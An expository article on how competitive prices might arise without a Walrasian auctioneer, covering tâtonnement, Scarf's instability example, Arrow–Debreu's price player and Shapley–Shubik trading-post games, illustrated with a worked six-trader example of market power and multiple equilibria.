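# How competitive prices can arise from strategic trade without an auctioneer

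## What the auctioneer does and what a trading game must replace

General equilibrium theory studies all the markets of an economy together, since the price of bread affects both the demand for butter and the baker's income. The French economist Léon Walras founded it in the 1870s by describing an economy as a system of equations, one for each market, in which the quantity people want to buy equals the quantity others want to sell. Later economists proved that prices solving such equations exist under broad conditions, and that trade at those prices leaves no gains from trade unused. They had much less to say about who sets the prices. Shubik (2019), in *Accounting and its Relationship to General Equilibrium Theory*, complained that the theory brings out the virtues of a price system but abstracts from how prices form.

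Textbooks explain competitive prices with an imaginary auctioneer, who announces prices and adjusts them until supply equals demand, before any trade takes place. From the 1970s on, Martin Shubik, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and others tried to replace him with strategic market games, whose rules turn any set of traders' offers into prices and trades. They asked whether self-interested players would reach the prices the auctioneer would have found.

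### An economy of six traders

An exchange economy is a set of traders, each with preferences over goods and a starting stock of them (an endowment), and has no production. A competitive equilibrium, or Walrasian equilibrium, of such an economy consists of prices and an allocation such that every market clears and each trader, taking the prices as given, gets the best bundle they can afford. Taking prices as given means planning around them as if no one could influence them.

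Suppose two sellers each own 1 unit of a good and no money, while four buyers each own 0.5 units of money and none of the good. The money is a commodity money, a good that people value for its own sake and also use as a means of payment. All six have the utility function log(good) + log(money). Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, everyone strongly wants at least a little of both.

Let p be the price of the good in money. A trader whose belongings are worth w picks the quantity x that maximises log(x) + log(w − px). This gives px = w/2, so she holds half her wealth in the good and half in money. A seller's wealth is p, so she keeps half a unit and sells the other half, whatever the price. A buyer's wealth is 0.5, so he spends 0.25 and receives 0.25/p units. The sellers together offer 1 unit and the buyers together want 1/p, so supply equals demand only at p = 1. One unit changes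 hands, each seller finishes with 0.5 of the good and 0.5 of money, and each buyer finishes with 0.25 of each.

This allocation is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change can benefit one trader without harming another. Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu independently found the modern proof in 1951, and Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, ranks it as the most important argument in neoclassical economics. Suppose another division of the 2 units of the good and 2 units of money made one trader better off and nobody worse off. At a price of 1, that trader's new bundle must cost more than her wealth, or she would have bought it already. For much the same reason, each of the other five traders' new bundles must cost at least that trader's wealth. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more than the traders' total wealth of 4. But 2 units of the good and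 2 units of money are worth exactly 4, so no such division exists.

The argument does not depend on how anyone arrived at the price of 1. The six traders have only one competitive price, but some economies have several, so the phrase "the competitive price" can be ambiguous. *An Example of a Trading Economy With Three Competitive Equilibria* (Shapley and Shubik, 1977) works out a numerical case with three.

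### Groping towards the price

Walras explained how an economy finds its equilibrium by a process he called tâtonnement, French for groping. In the modern textbook version, an auctioneer calls out a price for every good. Each trader works out how much of each good they would like to hold at those prices and reports that amount minus what they own. Economists call this difference excess demand, and it is negative for a good the trader wants to sell. The auctioneer adds up the reports for each good, raises the price where the total is positive, lowers it where the total is negative, and calls out the new prices. Trade starts only once every total is zero.

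For the six traders, total excess demand for the good is 1/p − 1. If the auctioneer opens at a price of 2, buyers want half a unit and sellers offer one unit, so excess demand is −0.5. If he changes the price each time by half the excess demand, he next calls 1.75, then 1.54, 1.36, 1.23 and so on towards 1.

The ban on early trade matters because early trades change what people end up with. Suppose one buyer spends his 0.25 at the opening price of 2 and gets 0.125 units from one of the sellers. The price that clears the market afterwards is still 1, because all six traders divide their wealth in the same proportions, so total demand doesn't depend on who holds what. But the buyer now ends up with about 0.19 of each good instead of 0.25, and the seller with 0.56 instead of 0.5. Where tastes differ, early trades change the final price too. Walras addressed this problem in the fourth edition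 of his book, in 1900, with written pledges, in which sellers commit themselves to quantities at suggested prices and deliver nothing until supply equals demand in every market at once (abstract of Walras, *Elements of Theoretical Economics*).

The auctioneer seems to be a later addition. According to *Léon Walras* (Maks and van Daal, 2020), Walras never used the fiction. One of his translators explains in a letter to the review *Inference* that theorists added it because they assumed buyers and sellers in a competitive market only take prices, which leaves nobody to change them. Walras also had an account in which traders do change prices, and it is much closer to a game than to price-setting by an auctioneer. *Decentralized Pricing and the Equivalence between Nash and Walrasian Equilibrium* (Mandel and Gintis, 2016) points to his description of free competition, where buyers openly outbid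 each other and sellers openly undercut each other.

The first of two problems with tâtonnement is that it needs every trader to report excess demand truthfully. Hammond (2016), in *Designing a strategyproof spot market mechanism with many traders*, notes that the literature on tâtonnement did not discuss strategy at all. In the six-trader example, suppose one seller claims she wants to sell only 0.366 units at any price, while the other five traders report truthfully. Supply is then 0.866 units, the auctioneer settles at a price of about 1.155, and she finishes with 0.634 of the good and 0.423 of money. She prefers that to the 0.5 of each she would get by telling the truth. She has market power, the ability to move the price by changing her own offer, and a process that assumes traders take prices as given gives her no reason not to use it.

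The second problem remains even if everybody is honest. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, constructed an economy with three goods and three traders in which the price never settles. Each trader owns one unit of one good, wants two goods in equal amounts, like left and right shoes, and has no use for the remaining good. The first trader owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2, the second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. The only competitive equilibrium has all three prices equal.

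Suppose instead that the auctioneer starts at prices of 2, 1 and 1. The first trader has an income of 2, and a pair of goods 1 and 2 costs 3, so he asks for two thirds of a unit of each. The second has an income of 1 and asks for half a unit each of goods 2 and 3. The third also has an income of 1 and asks for a third of a unit each of goods 3 and 1. Demand for good 1 is two thirds plus one third, exactly the one unit available, so the auctioneer leaves its price unchanged even though it is the only one out of line. Good 2 is short by a sixth of a unit and good 3 is in surplus by a sixth, so he raises the price of good 2 and cuts the price of good 3, although the two prices were equal. Good 2 then becomes the expensive good, and its owner grows richer and spends more on good 3. The high price passes to good 3 and then back to good 1.

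Scarf proved that this goes on for ever. When each price changes at a rate equal to excess demand, two quantities stay constant. The sum of the squared prices is constant because the total value of excess demand is always zero. The product of the three prices is also constant, which is special to his example. If prices start at 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6 and their product is 2. Three equal prices whose squares add up to 6 have a product of about 2.83, so the path can never reach equal prices. The prices instead circle through 1, 2, 1 and then 1, 1, 2 before returning to 2, 1, 1.

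Tâtonnement converges when there are only two goods, as in the example with six traders. It also converges when all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good increases excess demand for every other. Shoes that people want only in pairs are very far from meeting this condition. But Scarf also built unstable examples with smooth, ordinary-looking preferences, and concluded that instability is fairly common. He left open the possibility that the price-adjustment rule was wrong. Kumar and Shubik's *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* (2004) partly supports this possibility by showing that the same equilibrium can be unstable under one adjustment rule and stable under another. However, prices can also circle without an auctioneer. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), Anderson and colleagues ran Scarf's economy with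 human subjects who made their own bids and offers, and average prices orbited in the direction Scarf had predicted.

### A player who chooses the prices

Six years before Scarf's examples, Arrow and Debreu gave a general proof that competitive equilibrium exists, but expressly set aside whether prices move towards it. They turned the economy into something like a game so that they could borrow a result from game theory. In 1950 John Nash had proved that a large class of games have a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own.

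*Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) adds to the consumers and firms "a fictitious participant who chooses prices". In a version without firms, this price player picks nonnegative prices that add up to 1, and each trader picks a bundle they can afford at those prices. A trader's payoff is the utility of the bundle. The price player's payoff is the value of total excess demand, which is each good's price times its excess demand, summed over all goods. The price player therefore does best by setting positive prices only for the goods with the greatest excess demand, which is a crude version of the law of supply and demand.

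An equilibrium of this construction is also a competitive equilibrium. Each trader is already choosing their best affordable bundle, and markets clear. Traders always want more, so they spend their whole wealth, and the total value of excess demand, which is the price player's payoff, is zero. If any good were in excess demand, the price player could get a positive payoff by setting every other price to zero, so at an equilibrium no good is in excess demand. Since the total value is zero, any good left over must have a price of zero.

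It is only "something like" a game because the bundles a trader can afford depend on the prices, which another player chooses. In an ordinary game each player has a fixed set of strategies, so Debreu had to extend Nash's theorem to cover this case. According to Geanakoplos, Arrow had tried a different approach, giving each consumer an "anti-consumer" who aimed to punish them for overspending.

### When one trader departs

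This construction is fine as mathematics, but it doesn't sensibly describe what happens away from equilibrium, as *Trade Using One Commodity as a Means of Payment* (Shapley and Shubik, 1977) points out in its first footnote. If one trader departs from equilibrium, he can supposedly still buy and sell at the announced prices, but nothing explains where the goods come from, unless it is "out of the bottomless warehouses of the fictive player".

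Suppose that, at a price of 1, one buyer in the six-trader example asks for 0.4 units instead of 0.25, which he can afford. The other three buyers still ask for 0.25 each, so the buyers ask for 1.15 units in total, but the sellers have offered only 1. Under the rules, everyone receives what they chose, which is impossible here because the market is 0.15 units short.

Nobody will in fact depart, since 0.25 is the buyer's best choice at that price, and Arrow and Debreu never meant to describe a working market. But the claim that nobody gains by departing depends on what they would get if they did. In the Arrow–Debreu construction, a seller who holds back part of her stock leaves the price unchanged, so she never gains by holding back. Under the auctioneer who adds up reports, holding back took her from 0.5 and 0.5 to a bundle she liked better. The Arrow–Debreu construction therefore assumes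 price-taking, which one would like to derive from self-interest, when it specifies what follows a deviation.

Hammond tried to repair the construction while keeping the auctioneer. In his version, the auctioneer announces prices first, so traders know what they can afford when they choose, and the auctioneer's payoff falls as the mismatch between supply and demand grows. This makes the construction a proper game, and the equilibrium in which each player plans sensibly for every price is the competitive one. Traders could still break their promises, so Hammond adds a warehouse, where the organiser collects what traders have promised to supply before handing anything out, and excludes those who default. A warehouse was already implicit in Shapley and Shubik's own remedy, in which traders bring goods and money to a market and the rules set the price from the amounts brought.

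A strategic market game, then, must specify what happens out of equilibrium as well as in it. Each trader needs a set of actions that does not depend on what others do, such as bringing any amount of money up to the amount owned. For every combination of actions, including foolish and hostile ones, the rules must determine who ends up holding what, with totals that do not exceed what exists. If four buyers bring money and both sellers stay at home, the rules must determine whether the buyers get their money back. Mandel and Gintis make this requirement central to their model, in which traders post private prices and an exchange mechanism assigns a feasible allocation to every possible set of prices. With such rules, one can check whether any trader would gain by changing their own action, because each change has a definite consequence.

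### Three things "prices emerge" can mean

People who say that prices emerge from trade may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

One test of a trading game is whether its rules produce a price from any set of offers, regardless of how clever or selfish the traders are. The trading rule in Shapley's *Noncooperative General Exchange* (1974) divides the money bid for a good by the quantity supplied, which gives a price whenever both are positive. Arrow and Debreu's construction fails this test because a player chooses the price, and the trades may be impossible away from equilibrium.

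*Are the equilibrium prices of the game the competitive ones?* A rule that always yields a price may yield one that isn't competitive, because traders who can move the price will try to. Among the six traders, the sellers gain by selling less, and under many rules the buyers gain by bidding less. Selling less raises the price and bidding less lowers it, but both reduce trade. If the game has several equilibria or the economy has several competitive prices, we have to compare the set of equilibrium prices with the set of competitive prices.

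*Do traders reach equilibrium over time?* Traders may never reach a Nash equilibrium, even though none would want to leave it once there. In Scarf's economy, prices would stay at the single competitive equilibrium if they started there, but from other starting points the auctioneer's adjustments circle it forever. Traders who adjust their own bids might do better or worse than the auctioneer, depending on what they observe and whether they trade along the way.

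## Trading posts: how bids and offers produce a price

A trading post is a market for one good where nobody names a price. Sellers bring the good, buyers bring money, and an operator divides the money among the sellers and the good among the buyers. In 1977 Shapley and Shubik modeled an economy made up of such posts. One good serves as money and every other good has its own post, so ten goods require nine posts. Shapley and Shubik introduced money because a trader might want to sell in one market and buy in another, according to Hervés-Beloso and Moreno-García in *Walrasian Analysis via Two-Player Games*.

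### From offers to a price

Each trader decides how much of each good to offer and how much money to bid for it, without knowing what the others have decided. Traders can't offer more of a good than they own, or bid more money in total than they hold at the start. They receive the revenue from their sales only when trading is over, so they can't spend it on bids.

At each post, the operator adds up the offers to get a total quantity Q of the good, and adds up the bids to get a total B of money. The price is p = B/Q. A trader who offered q units receives pq in money, and a trader who bid b receives b/p units of the good. Sellers therefore divide the money in proportion to their offers, and buyers divide the good in proportion to their bids.

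Payouts always equal what traders put in, since sellers together receive pQ, which is B, and buyers together receive B/p, which is Q. Among the six traders, one buyer caused a shortage in Arrow and Debreu's market by asking for 0.4 units. At a trading post he can only bid money, so he bids 0.4 instead of 0.25. If the other three buyers still bid 0.25 each and the sellers offer 1 unit, the price rises to 1.15. He gets about 0.35 units and the others get about 0.22 each, which adds up to the 1 unit offered.

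The formula gives no sensible price if there are no bids or no offers, so the rules must cover that case separately, and papers differ on how. In *On Cobb-Douglas Preferences in Bilateral Oligopoly* (Dickson, 2013), the post closes and everyone keeps what they brought. In *An introduction to perfect and imperfect competition via bilateral oligopoly* (Dickson and Tonin, 2021), the price is zero and bids are still deducted, so buyers who bid for a good that nobody offers lose their money.

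### Must everything be for sale?

In Shapley and Shubik's version, traders must send their whole stock of every good except money to the posts. A farmer who wants to eat some of her own apples has to bid for them like everyone else. This fixes Q in advance, so each trader decides only how much money to bid at each post.

In 1978 Pradeep Dubey and Martin Shubik analysed a version where traders choose how much to offer. The farmer can keep some apples at home, or both sell apples and bid for them at the same post.

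The example with six traders, two sellers with 1 unit of the good each and four buyers with 0.5 units of money each, needs Dubey and Shubik's version, in which a seller can hold back what she wants to keep. If the sellers had to offer everything, they would have no money to buy any of the good back, since their revenue comes too late to spend. They would finish with none of it, the worst possible result for someone with the utility function log(good) + log(money). This is an extreme case of the shortage of money that can affect trading posts generally.

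### How a trader's own action moves the price

A seller who offers q units receives qB/Q. If she offers a little more, she earns the price on the extra amount, but the extra supply also lowers the price of everything else she sells. Differentiating qB/Q with respect to q gives her marginal revenue, the extra money per extra unit offered:

marginal revenue = p(1 − q/Q)

A seller with half the market therefore earns only half the price on an extra unit, while a seller with a thousandth of the market earns 99.9% of the price.

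A buyer who bids b receives bQ/B units. Extra money buys extra units, but it also raises the price of the units he was already getting. His marginal cost, the extra money he must bid to get one more unit, is

marginal cost = p/(1 − b/B)

A buyer whose bid is a quarter of the total pays a third more than the price for an extra unit. Price-taking is the special case where a trader's shares of total offers and bids, q/Q and b/B, are both zero, so it doesn't have to be assumed. It holds approximately for small traders but not for large ones.

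Dickson describes the post as two linked contests, in which sellers compete for shares of the money and buyers compete for shares of the good. Buyers and sellers choose at the same time, so no seller can expect her own offer to change B, the total money bid. Any extra revenue she gets by offering more comes out of the other sellers' shares. Sellers as a group would do best to offer almost nothing and collect the same money, and only competition among them prevents this. With these preferences, a lone seller would always prefer to offer less, so the post needs at least two traders on each side.

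When someone both sells and buys the same good, the two formulas combine, and an extra unit costs her p(1 − q/Q)/(1 − b/B). The two factors cancel if her share of the bids, b/B, equals her share of the offers, q/Q, which means she buys back exactly what she put in. She then faces the market price and gains nothing by moving it. Market power therefore depends on the gap between what a trader sells and what she buys. In the version where everything is for sale, someone who owns half of all the apples has little market power if she also eats nearly half of them.

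### Solving the six-trader example

A seller chooses q to maximise log(1 − q) + log(qB/Q). Offering a little more costs her 1/(1 − q) in utility, because she keeps less of the good, and gains her 1/q − 1/Q, because she gets more money. At her best choice the two are equal:

1/q − 1/Q = 1/(1 − q)

For any given Q, only one q solves this equation, so all sellers offer the same amount. With k sellers, Q = kq, and the solution is

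q = (k − 1)/(2k − 1)

A buyer with m units of money solves the same problem as a seller, with money in place of the good. With k buyers, each bids the fraction (k − 1)/(2k − 1) of his money.

Each of the two sellers therefore offers 1/3 of a unit, so Q = 2/3. Each of the four buyers bids 3/7 of his 0.5, or 3/14, so B = 6/7. The price is 6/7 divided by 2/3, which is 9/7 or about 1.29. Sellers offer less and buyers bid less than they would in the competitive equilibrium.

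The table shows how much each side's restraint contributes. In the middle two rows, one side allows for its effect on the price and the other takes the price as given.

| Who allows for their effect on the price | Good offered | Money bid | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (competitive equilibrium) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sellers only | 2/3 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Buyers only | 1 | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| Everybody (trading post) | 2/3 | 6/7 | 9/7 |

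The sellers push the price up more than the buyers pull it down because each of the two sellers has half of her side of the market, while each of the four buyers has a quarter of his.

The second row is close to the oldest theory of market power. In 1838 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot imagined two owners of identical springs who choose how much water to sell, and he represented the buyers only by a demand curve. Dickson and Tonin point out that this implicitly brings back the auctioneer. It also treats the buyers as price-takers, even if there are only two. At a trading post the same rules apply to buyers and sellers, and each trader's power follows from their share of the market.

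### Why the outcome is inefficient

In the trading-post equilibrium, each seller finishes with 2/3 of a unit of the good and 3/7 of a unit of money, and each buyer with 1/6 and 2/7. With this utility function, the most a trader would pay per unit for a little more of the good is their money divided by their holding of the good. That is 12/7 for a buyer (2/7 divided by 1/6) and 9/14 for a seller (3/7 divided by 2/3).

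By the formulas, a buyer with a quarter of the bids faces a marginal cost of 9/7 divided by 3/4, which is 12/7, or about 1.71. A seller with half the offers has a marginal revenue of 9/7 times 1/2, which is 9/14, or about 0.64. These equal the buyers' and sellers' values for the good, so everyone is doing the best they can, even though buyers value the good more than sellers do.

That gap means the traders have left gains from trade unused. Suppose that after the post closes, one seller sells a buyer 0.05 units for 0.05 of money. The seller goes from 0.667 of the good and 0.429 of money to 0.617 and 0.479, and the buyer goes from 0.167 and 0.286 to 0.217 and 0.236. Both are better off and nobody else is affected, so the equilibrium is not Pareto efficient. Neither could have got this deal at the post, where the seller would have earned only about 0.64 per extra unit and the buyer would have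 paid about 1.71, because each would also have worsened the price of everything else they traded.

The sellers nevertheless prefer this equilibrium to the competitive one. Compared with the competitive allocation, each seller's gain is equivalent to receiving about 7% more of both goods, and each buyer's loss is equivalent to receiving about 13% less of both.

### The right price with the wrong trades

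Now suppose there are two sellers and only two buyers, and each buyer has 1 unit of money. The two sides are symmetric, so each seller offers 1/3 of her good and each buyer bids 1/3 of his money. The price is 1, the same as the competitive price. But only 2/3 of a unit of the good changes hands, whereas competitive traders would exchange a full unit.

Yebarth (2025), in *On Taxation Policy in Strategic Bilateral Exchange*, works through the general case with n traders on each side, drawn from work by Jean Gabszewicz and Lisa Grazzini. The price is 1 for every n, and each trader offers (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of what they own, always less than the competitive half. Sellers value the good at (n − 1)/n and buyers at n/(n − 1). With two traders on each side, sellers value it at 1/2 and buyers at 2.

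Market power benefits nobody here. Each trader ends up with 2/3 of a unit of what they started with and 1/3 of the other good, and would need about 6% more of both to be as well off as in the competitive outcome of half a unit of each. Sellers offer less to raise the price and buyers bid less to lower it, so the price stays at its competitive level but less is traded. No trader can gain by trading more alone. If one seller offered half a unit while the others kept their offers and bids unchanged, the price would fall to 0.8 and she would finish with 0.5 of the good and 0.4 of money, which she likes less than 2/3 and 1/3.

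So a competitive price does not imply a competitive allocation. Prices alone would not reveal market power in this market. To detect it, an observer would need to know how much people traded, or how much more they would have liked to trade at that price.

Gabszewicz and Grazzini also proposed a remedy, which Yebarth reviews. A government taxes what traders own before the post opens, then gives the proceeds to the other side in proportion to what each trader offers or bids. For the six traders, the right rates are a quarter of the sellers' good and an eighth of the buyers' money. The sellers then offer a third of what they have left and keep half a unit each, and the buyers keep 0.25 of money each. Everyone ends up with the competitive allocation, although the price at the post is 1.5. The government in effect carries out the trades that the traders had held back. But to set the rates, it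 must know the traders' tastes and how many there are on each side, and the trading post was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

### A warning about the example

The arithmetic was easy because B dropped out of the seller's equation. With logarithmic utility, log(qB/Q) splits into log(B) and log(q/Q), and only the second part depends on her offer. The sellers' offers and the buyers' bids therefore don't depend on each other. Dickson warns that this independence is peculiar to Cobb-Douglas preferences, which include this utility function. With other preferences, each side has to guess what the other will do, and some familiar conclusions can fail. For example, an extra seller may leave the existing sellers better off if buyers who expect more supply bid enough extra money.

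Dickson and Tonin solve a case where the sellers' offers depend on whether the buyers use their market power, unlike in the six-trader example. Two sellers own 3 units of a good each and have utility log(1 + good) + money. Two buyers own 5 units of money each, and each would buy 3 − p units if he took the price p as given. At the trading post, each seller offers about 1.44 units, each buyer bids about 1.12 units of money, and the price is about 0.78. If the buyers instead take the price as given and the sellers anticipate their demand, each seller offers about 1.71 units and the price is about 1.29. In both cases the sellers offer much less than at the competitive price of about 0.62, where each would supply about 2.38 units.

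### Bidding blind, and who runs the post

Traders commit themselves before they know the price. One of the six buyers, bidding 3/14, expects to get 1/6 of a unit. If one seller fails to turn up, the price doubles to 18/7 and the buyer gets only 1/12 of a unit for the same money. He can't withdraw his bid or set a maximum price of 1.5 in advance. In a Nash equilibrium this never happens, because everyone correctly anticipates everyone else, but that is hard for people who meet only once. Real traders would want to protect themselves with limit orders, which are offers to trade only at a stated price or better. *Perfect Competition in an Oligopoly (including Bilateral Monopoly)* (Dubey and Sondermann, 2006) studies a market with such orders.

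The result can also depend on what traders know when they commit. If the buyers in Dickson and Tonin's example see the sellers' offers before they bid, each seller offers about 1.47 units instead of 1.44, because she knows that a larger supply will lead the buyers to bid more money. The price falls slightly, to about 0.76. Among the six traders, the order of moves makes no difference, because the buyers bid 6/7 in total whatever the sellers offer.

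A second objection is that someone still has to run the post. The job is much smaller than the auctioneer's, because the operator only has to weigh, count and divide, without announcing prices or asking anyone what they want. But he must hold everyone's offers and bids at the same time and distribute them honestly. The model assumes this work uses no resources, and it doesn't explain who set up a single post for each good or why everyone uses it.

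It is harder to explain why everyone uses the post, because the equilibrium itself gives people a reason to trade elsewhere. The seller and buyer who traded 0.05 units after the post closed both gained, and any other such pair among the six traders could do the same. The equilibrium holds only if private deals are impossible, or at least too much trouble, because traders who expected to make them would send different offers and bids to the post.

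## Which equilibria exist: no trade, many outcomes and unequal prices

The six traders have a second Nash equilibrium, in which nobody trades. If everyone else stays away, a seller who brings the good finds no money at the post, and a buyer who brings money finds nothing to buy. Nobody gains by turning up alone, whether or not the rules return what they brought, so no trade is an equilibrium. It leaves each of the six with none of one good, which is the worst result they can have. The same argument applies to any trading post, whatever the number of traders or their tastes.

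No trade is always a Nash equilibrium of the game, so proving that an equilibrium exists does not show that trading posts work. The proof must show that an active equilibrium exists, one in which people trade.

The standard theorems don't apply directly because they need payoffs that change gradually. Suppose the sellers have brought 1 unit and no other buyer bids. A buyer gets the whole unit with any positive bid, however small, but gets nothing if he bids nothing. He therefore has no best bid, since a smaller positive bid would always be better. Bailey, Kozlovskaya and Ray use this argument in *A Difficulty in Characterising Mixed Nash Equilibria in a Strategic Market Game* (2025) to show that one seller and one buyer never trade at a post.

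### Seeding the post

Dubey and Shubik dealt with the problem in 1978 by having an outside agency place a tiny amount ε of both money and the good at each post before the traders arrive. Every post then has a price whatever the traders do, and a lone seller can always sell a little to the agency. In *A Strategic Market Game with Complete Markets*, Amir, Sahi and colleagues (1990) give a proof along these lines that covers both Dubey and Shubik's economy and economies with a separate post for every pair of goods.

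The proof starts with a fixed ε. Given the others' actions, each trader has exactly one best final bundle, though often several combinations of offers and bids lead to it. These combinations are the trader's best replies, and they don't jump when the others change their actions slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used in 1950, then guarantees a set of actions in which everyone's action is a best reply to the rest, which is an equilibrium of the altered game.

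Next, ε shrinks to zero. Amir and his co-authors show that no price goes to zero or infinity as this happens, because every price stays between 1/D and D for some number D that doesn't depend on ε. Roughly, if one unit of a good bought an enormous amount of another, someone who owned the first good would gain by offering more of it. With prices bounded, the equilibria of the altered games approach an equilibrium of the original game. Dubey and Shubik called such a limit an equilibrium point.

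Among the six traders, when ε = 0.1, each seller offers 0.359 units, each buyer bids 0.218 and the price is 1.19. When ε = 0.01, these values become 0.337, 0.215 and 1.27. As ε approaches zero, they approach their values in the active equilibrium, which are 1/3, 3/14 and 9/7. No trade isn't an equilibrium point here, because each seller offers more than a third of a unit however small ε is.

### How much there must be to gain

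The argument so far does not rule out no trade as the limit. In *"Nice" trivial equilibria in strategic market games*, Cordella and Jaskold Gabszewicz (1998) constructed an economy that meets all of Dubey and Shubik's assumptions but has no trade as its only equilibrium point. They called such an equilibrium "nice" because it survives the agency's test, and they attributed it to the intensity of competition.

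Dickson and Hartley (2011) worked out exactly when this happens at a single post where each trader may buy or sell, but not both (*Trade in bilateral oligopoly with endogenous market formation*). In their example, three traders value a unit of the good at α, given what they start with, and three others value it at 1, with α below 1. Only traders in the first group can be sellers, and only those in the second can be buyers. The largest seller makes at least a third of the offers, so an extra unit earns her at most two thirds of the price. She sells only if this is more than α, so the price must be above 3α/2. The largest buyer makes at least a third of the bids, so an extra unit costs him at least one and a half times the price. He buys only if this is less than 1, so the price must be below 2/3. Both conditions can hold only if α is below 4/9.

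If the buyers value the good twice as much as the sellers do (α = 1/2), nobody trades, although competitive traders would. With an agency at the post they trade a little, but their trades shrink to zero as ε does. By the same reasoning, trade requires α to be below 1/4 with two traders on each side and below 0.81 with ten.

Shapley hoped for a theorem that every post has either an actual price or a "virtual" one. At a virtual price, nobody would want to trade even if an outsider brought large amounts of money and the good in the ratio given by that price. A post with a virtual price would have a good reason to be closed. Busetto and Codognato (2006), in *\`Very nice' trivial equilibria in strategic market games*, showed that Cordella and Gabszewicz's economy has neither kind of price, so no such theorem holds under Dubey and Shubik's assumptions. Dickson and Hartley showed that a virtual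 price exists only if there are no gains from trade.

The obstacle disappears if traders can buy and sell the same good at the same post, which stock traders call a wash sale. According to Dickson and Hartley, James Peck, Karl Shell and Stephen Spear proved in 1992 that an equilibrium with trade then exists whenever there are gains from trade, however small. By the formulas for marginal revenue and marginal cost, a trader whose share of the bids equals her share of the offers faces the market price itself, so she trades until she values the good at that price. If every trader at an open post were in this position, they would all value the good equally and no gains from trade would remain. So as long as something keeps the post open, gains from trade lead somebody to buy or sell on balance.

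In the proof by Amir and colleagues, wash sales keep the trading posts open. Each trader has several ways to reach their best bundle and picks the one that sends as much as possible to the posts, adding offers and bids in proportion so that the price doesn't change. The amounts at the posts then can't fall to zero as ε shrinks. Amir and colleagues state the conditions as at least two owners of each good and at least two people who want more of it, but their formal model also assumes that everyone starts with some of every good. In 2025, Bailey and colleagues described the existence of active equilibria as an open question. That seems too pessimistic for economies where everyone owns some of every good, but fair for those where some traders own none of a good and so can't make wash sales in it.

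### Why the six traders have only one active equilibrium

The sellers in the six-trader example have no money and the buyers have none of the good, so wash sales are impossible and each trader makes one decision. In an active equilibrium all six must trade, since a seller who stays out ends up with no money, a buyer who stays out ends up with none of the good, and either could do better with even a small offer or bid.

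The solution from the previous section is then the only one. For any total Q, only one offer satisfies a seller's condition, so both sellers must offer the same amount, which can only be 1/3. Likewise, each buyer must bid 3/14. With the others' actions fixed, each trader's payoff rises until their offer or bid reaches this amount and falls beyond it, so these offers and bids are best replies.

A diagram gives the same answer. *The strategic Marshallian cross* (Dickson and Hartley, 2005) defines supply and demand curves that allow for market power. For each price, the curves show the total amounts offered and demanded that would be consistent with an equilibrium at that price. Among the six traders, supply is 2/3 at every price and demand is 6/7 divided by the price, so the curves cross once, at a price of 9/7.

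With other preferences, the curves may cross more than once. The strategic demand curve always slopes down, but a higher price makes sellers richer, so they may keep more of the good for themselves. Dickson and Hartley show that the curves cross at most once if no seller would supply less at a higher price when taking prices as given. Competitive supply can bend backwards for the same reason, which is one way an economy can have several competitive equilibria, like the three in Shapley and Shubik's example. Not all the ambiguity about prices therefore comes from the game.

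Economies with several trading posts can have multiple equilibria for further reasons. VanDerHeyden (1977), in *Uniqueness of Noncooperative Equilibria in a Trading Economy*, gave an example showing that uniqueness does not hold in general. When each person's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each good, he traced the multiplicity to traders who don't bid on some goods or whose bids are limited by the money they have.

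### Many outcomes from buying and selling at once

Wash sales create many more equilibria. Suppose a trader at a post with a price of 2 offers one more unit of the good and bids 2 more units of money. The price stays at 2, and she gets her unit and her money back. But the post is now bigger, so each of the other traders has a smaller share of it and less power over the price, and will want to trade more.

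Consider two farmers who each own 3 units of the good and 1 of money, and two merchants who each own 1 unit of the good and 3 of money. All four have the utility function log(good) + log(money). In the competitive equilibrium the price is 1, each farmer sells 1 unit and everyone finishes with 2 units of each. Now suppose they trade at a trading post, where each farmer adds a wash bid of w units of money to her sale and each merchant adds a wash offer of w units of the good to his purchase. The price is 1 for every w, and all the rows in the table are Nash equilibria.

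| Wash bid or offer w | Units each farmer sells on balance | Farmer's final good and money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2.67 and 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 2.48 and 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 2.28 and 1.72 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 2.19 and 1.81 |

Each value of w between 0 and 1 gives a different equilibrium, and the game does not determine which one occurs. All four traders are better off with a larger w, but none of them can achieve this alone, because a trader's own wash sales only help the others.

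Wash sales can also change the price. If only the farmers make wash bids, again of 1 unit of money each, the price is about 1.06 and each farmer sells about 0.69 units. Their bids reduce the merchants' share of total bids, so the merchants hold back less.

At a single post with n traders, we can describe the set of equilibria by choosing n numbers freely: the price and the net trades of all but one trader. The last trader's net trade follows because purchases equal sales. Each trader must move only part of the way towards the bundle they would choose at that price. Each trader's best-reply condition then determines how much the others must offer in total, and these totals determine everyone's offers and bids. The result is an equilibrium as long as nobody has to offer or bid a negative amount or more than they own.

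So the equilibria of the two farmers and two merchants form a four-dimensional set, while describing every way of dividing the two goods among four people takes six dimensions. With two traders, both numbers are 2, and equilibrium allocations can fill a region. Amir and his co-authors credit Shapley with constructing such a region. Peck, Shell and Spear (1992) studied the existence and structure of these equilibria, and Dickson and Hartley cite that study for the point that having many equilibria is inherent in a game that allows wash sales. When there are several competitive equilibria, they are usually separate points, so the game narrows down the outcome far less than competitive theory does.

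Letting traders randomise their bids may not add to this. Bailey and colleagues studied equilibria in which each trader faces at most two possible totals of offers and bids from the others, and found that the price and the final bundles are always certain. They could not extend the result to more general randomising.

### One good at two prices

In a competitive equilibrium a good must have one price, since otherwise people would buy it where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. This reasoning can fail at trading posts, because moving an order from one post to another changes both prices. *How large should you be in a market?* (Gobillard, 2006) gives a simple example with two posts for the same good. Each post has 1 unit of the good, but one has 6 units of money and the other has 4, so the prices are 6 and 4. A buyer who has bid 1 unit of money at each post gets 1/6 + 1/4 ≈ 0.417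 units. If he moves his whole bid to the cheaper post, the price there rises to 5 and he gets only 0.4 units.

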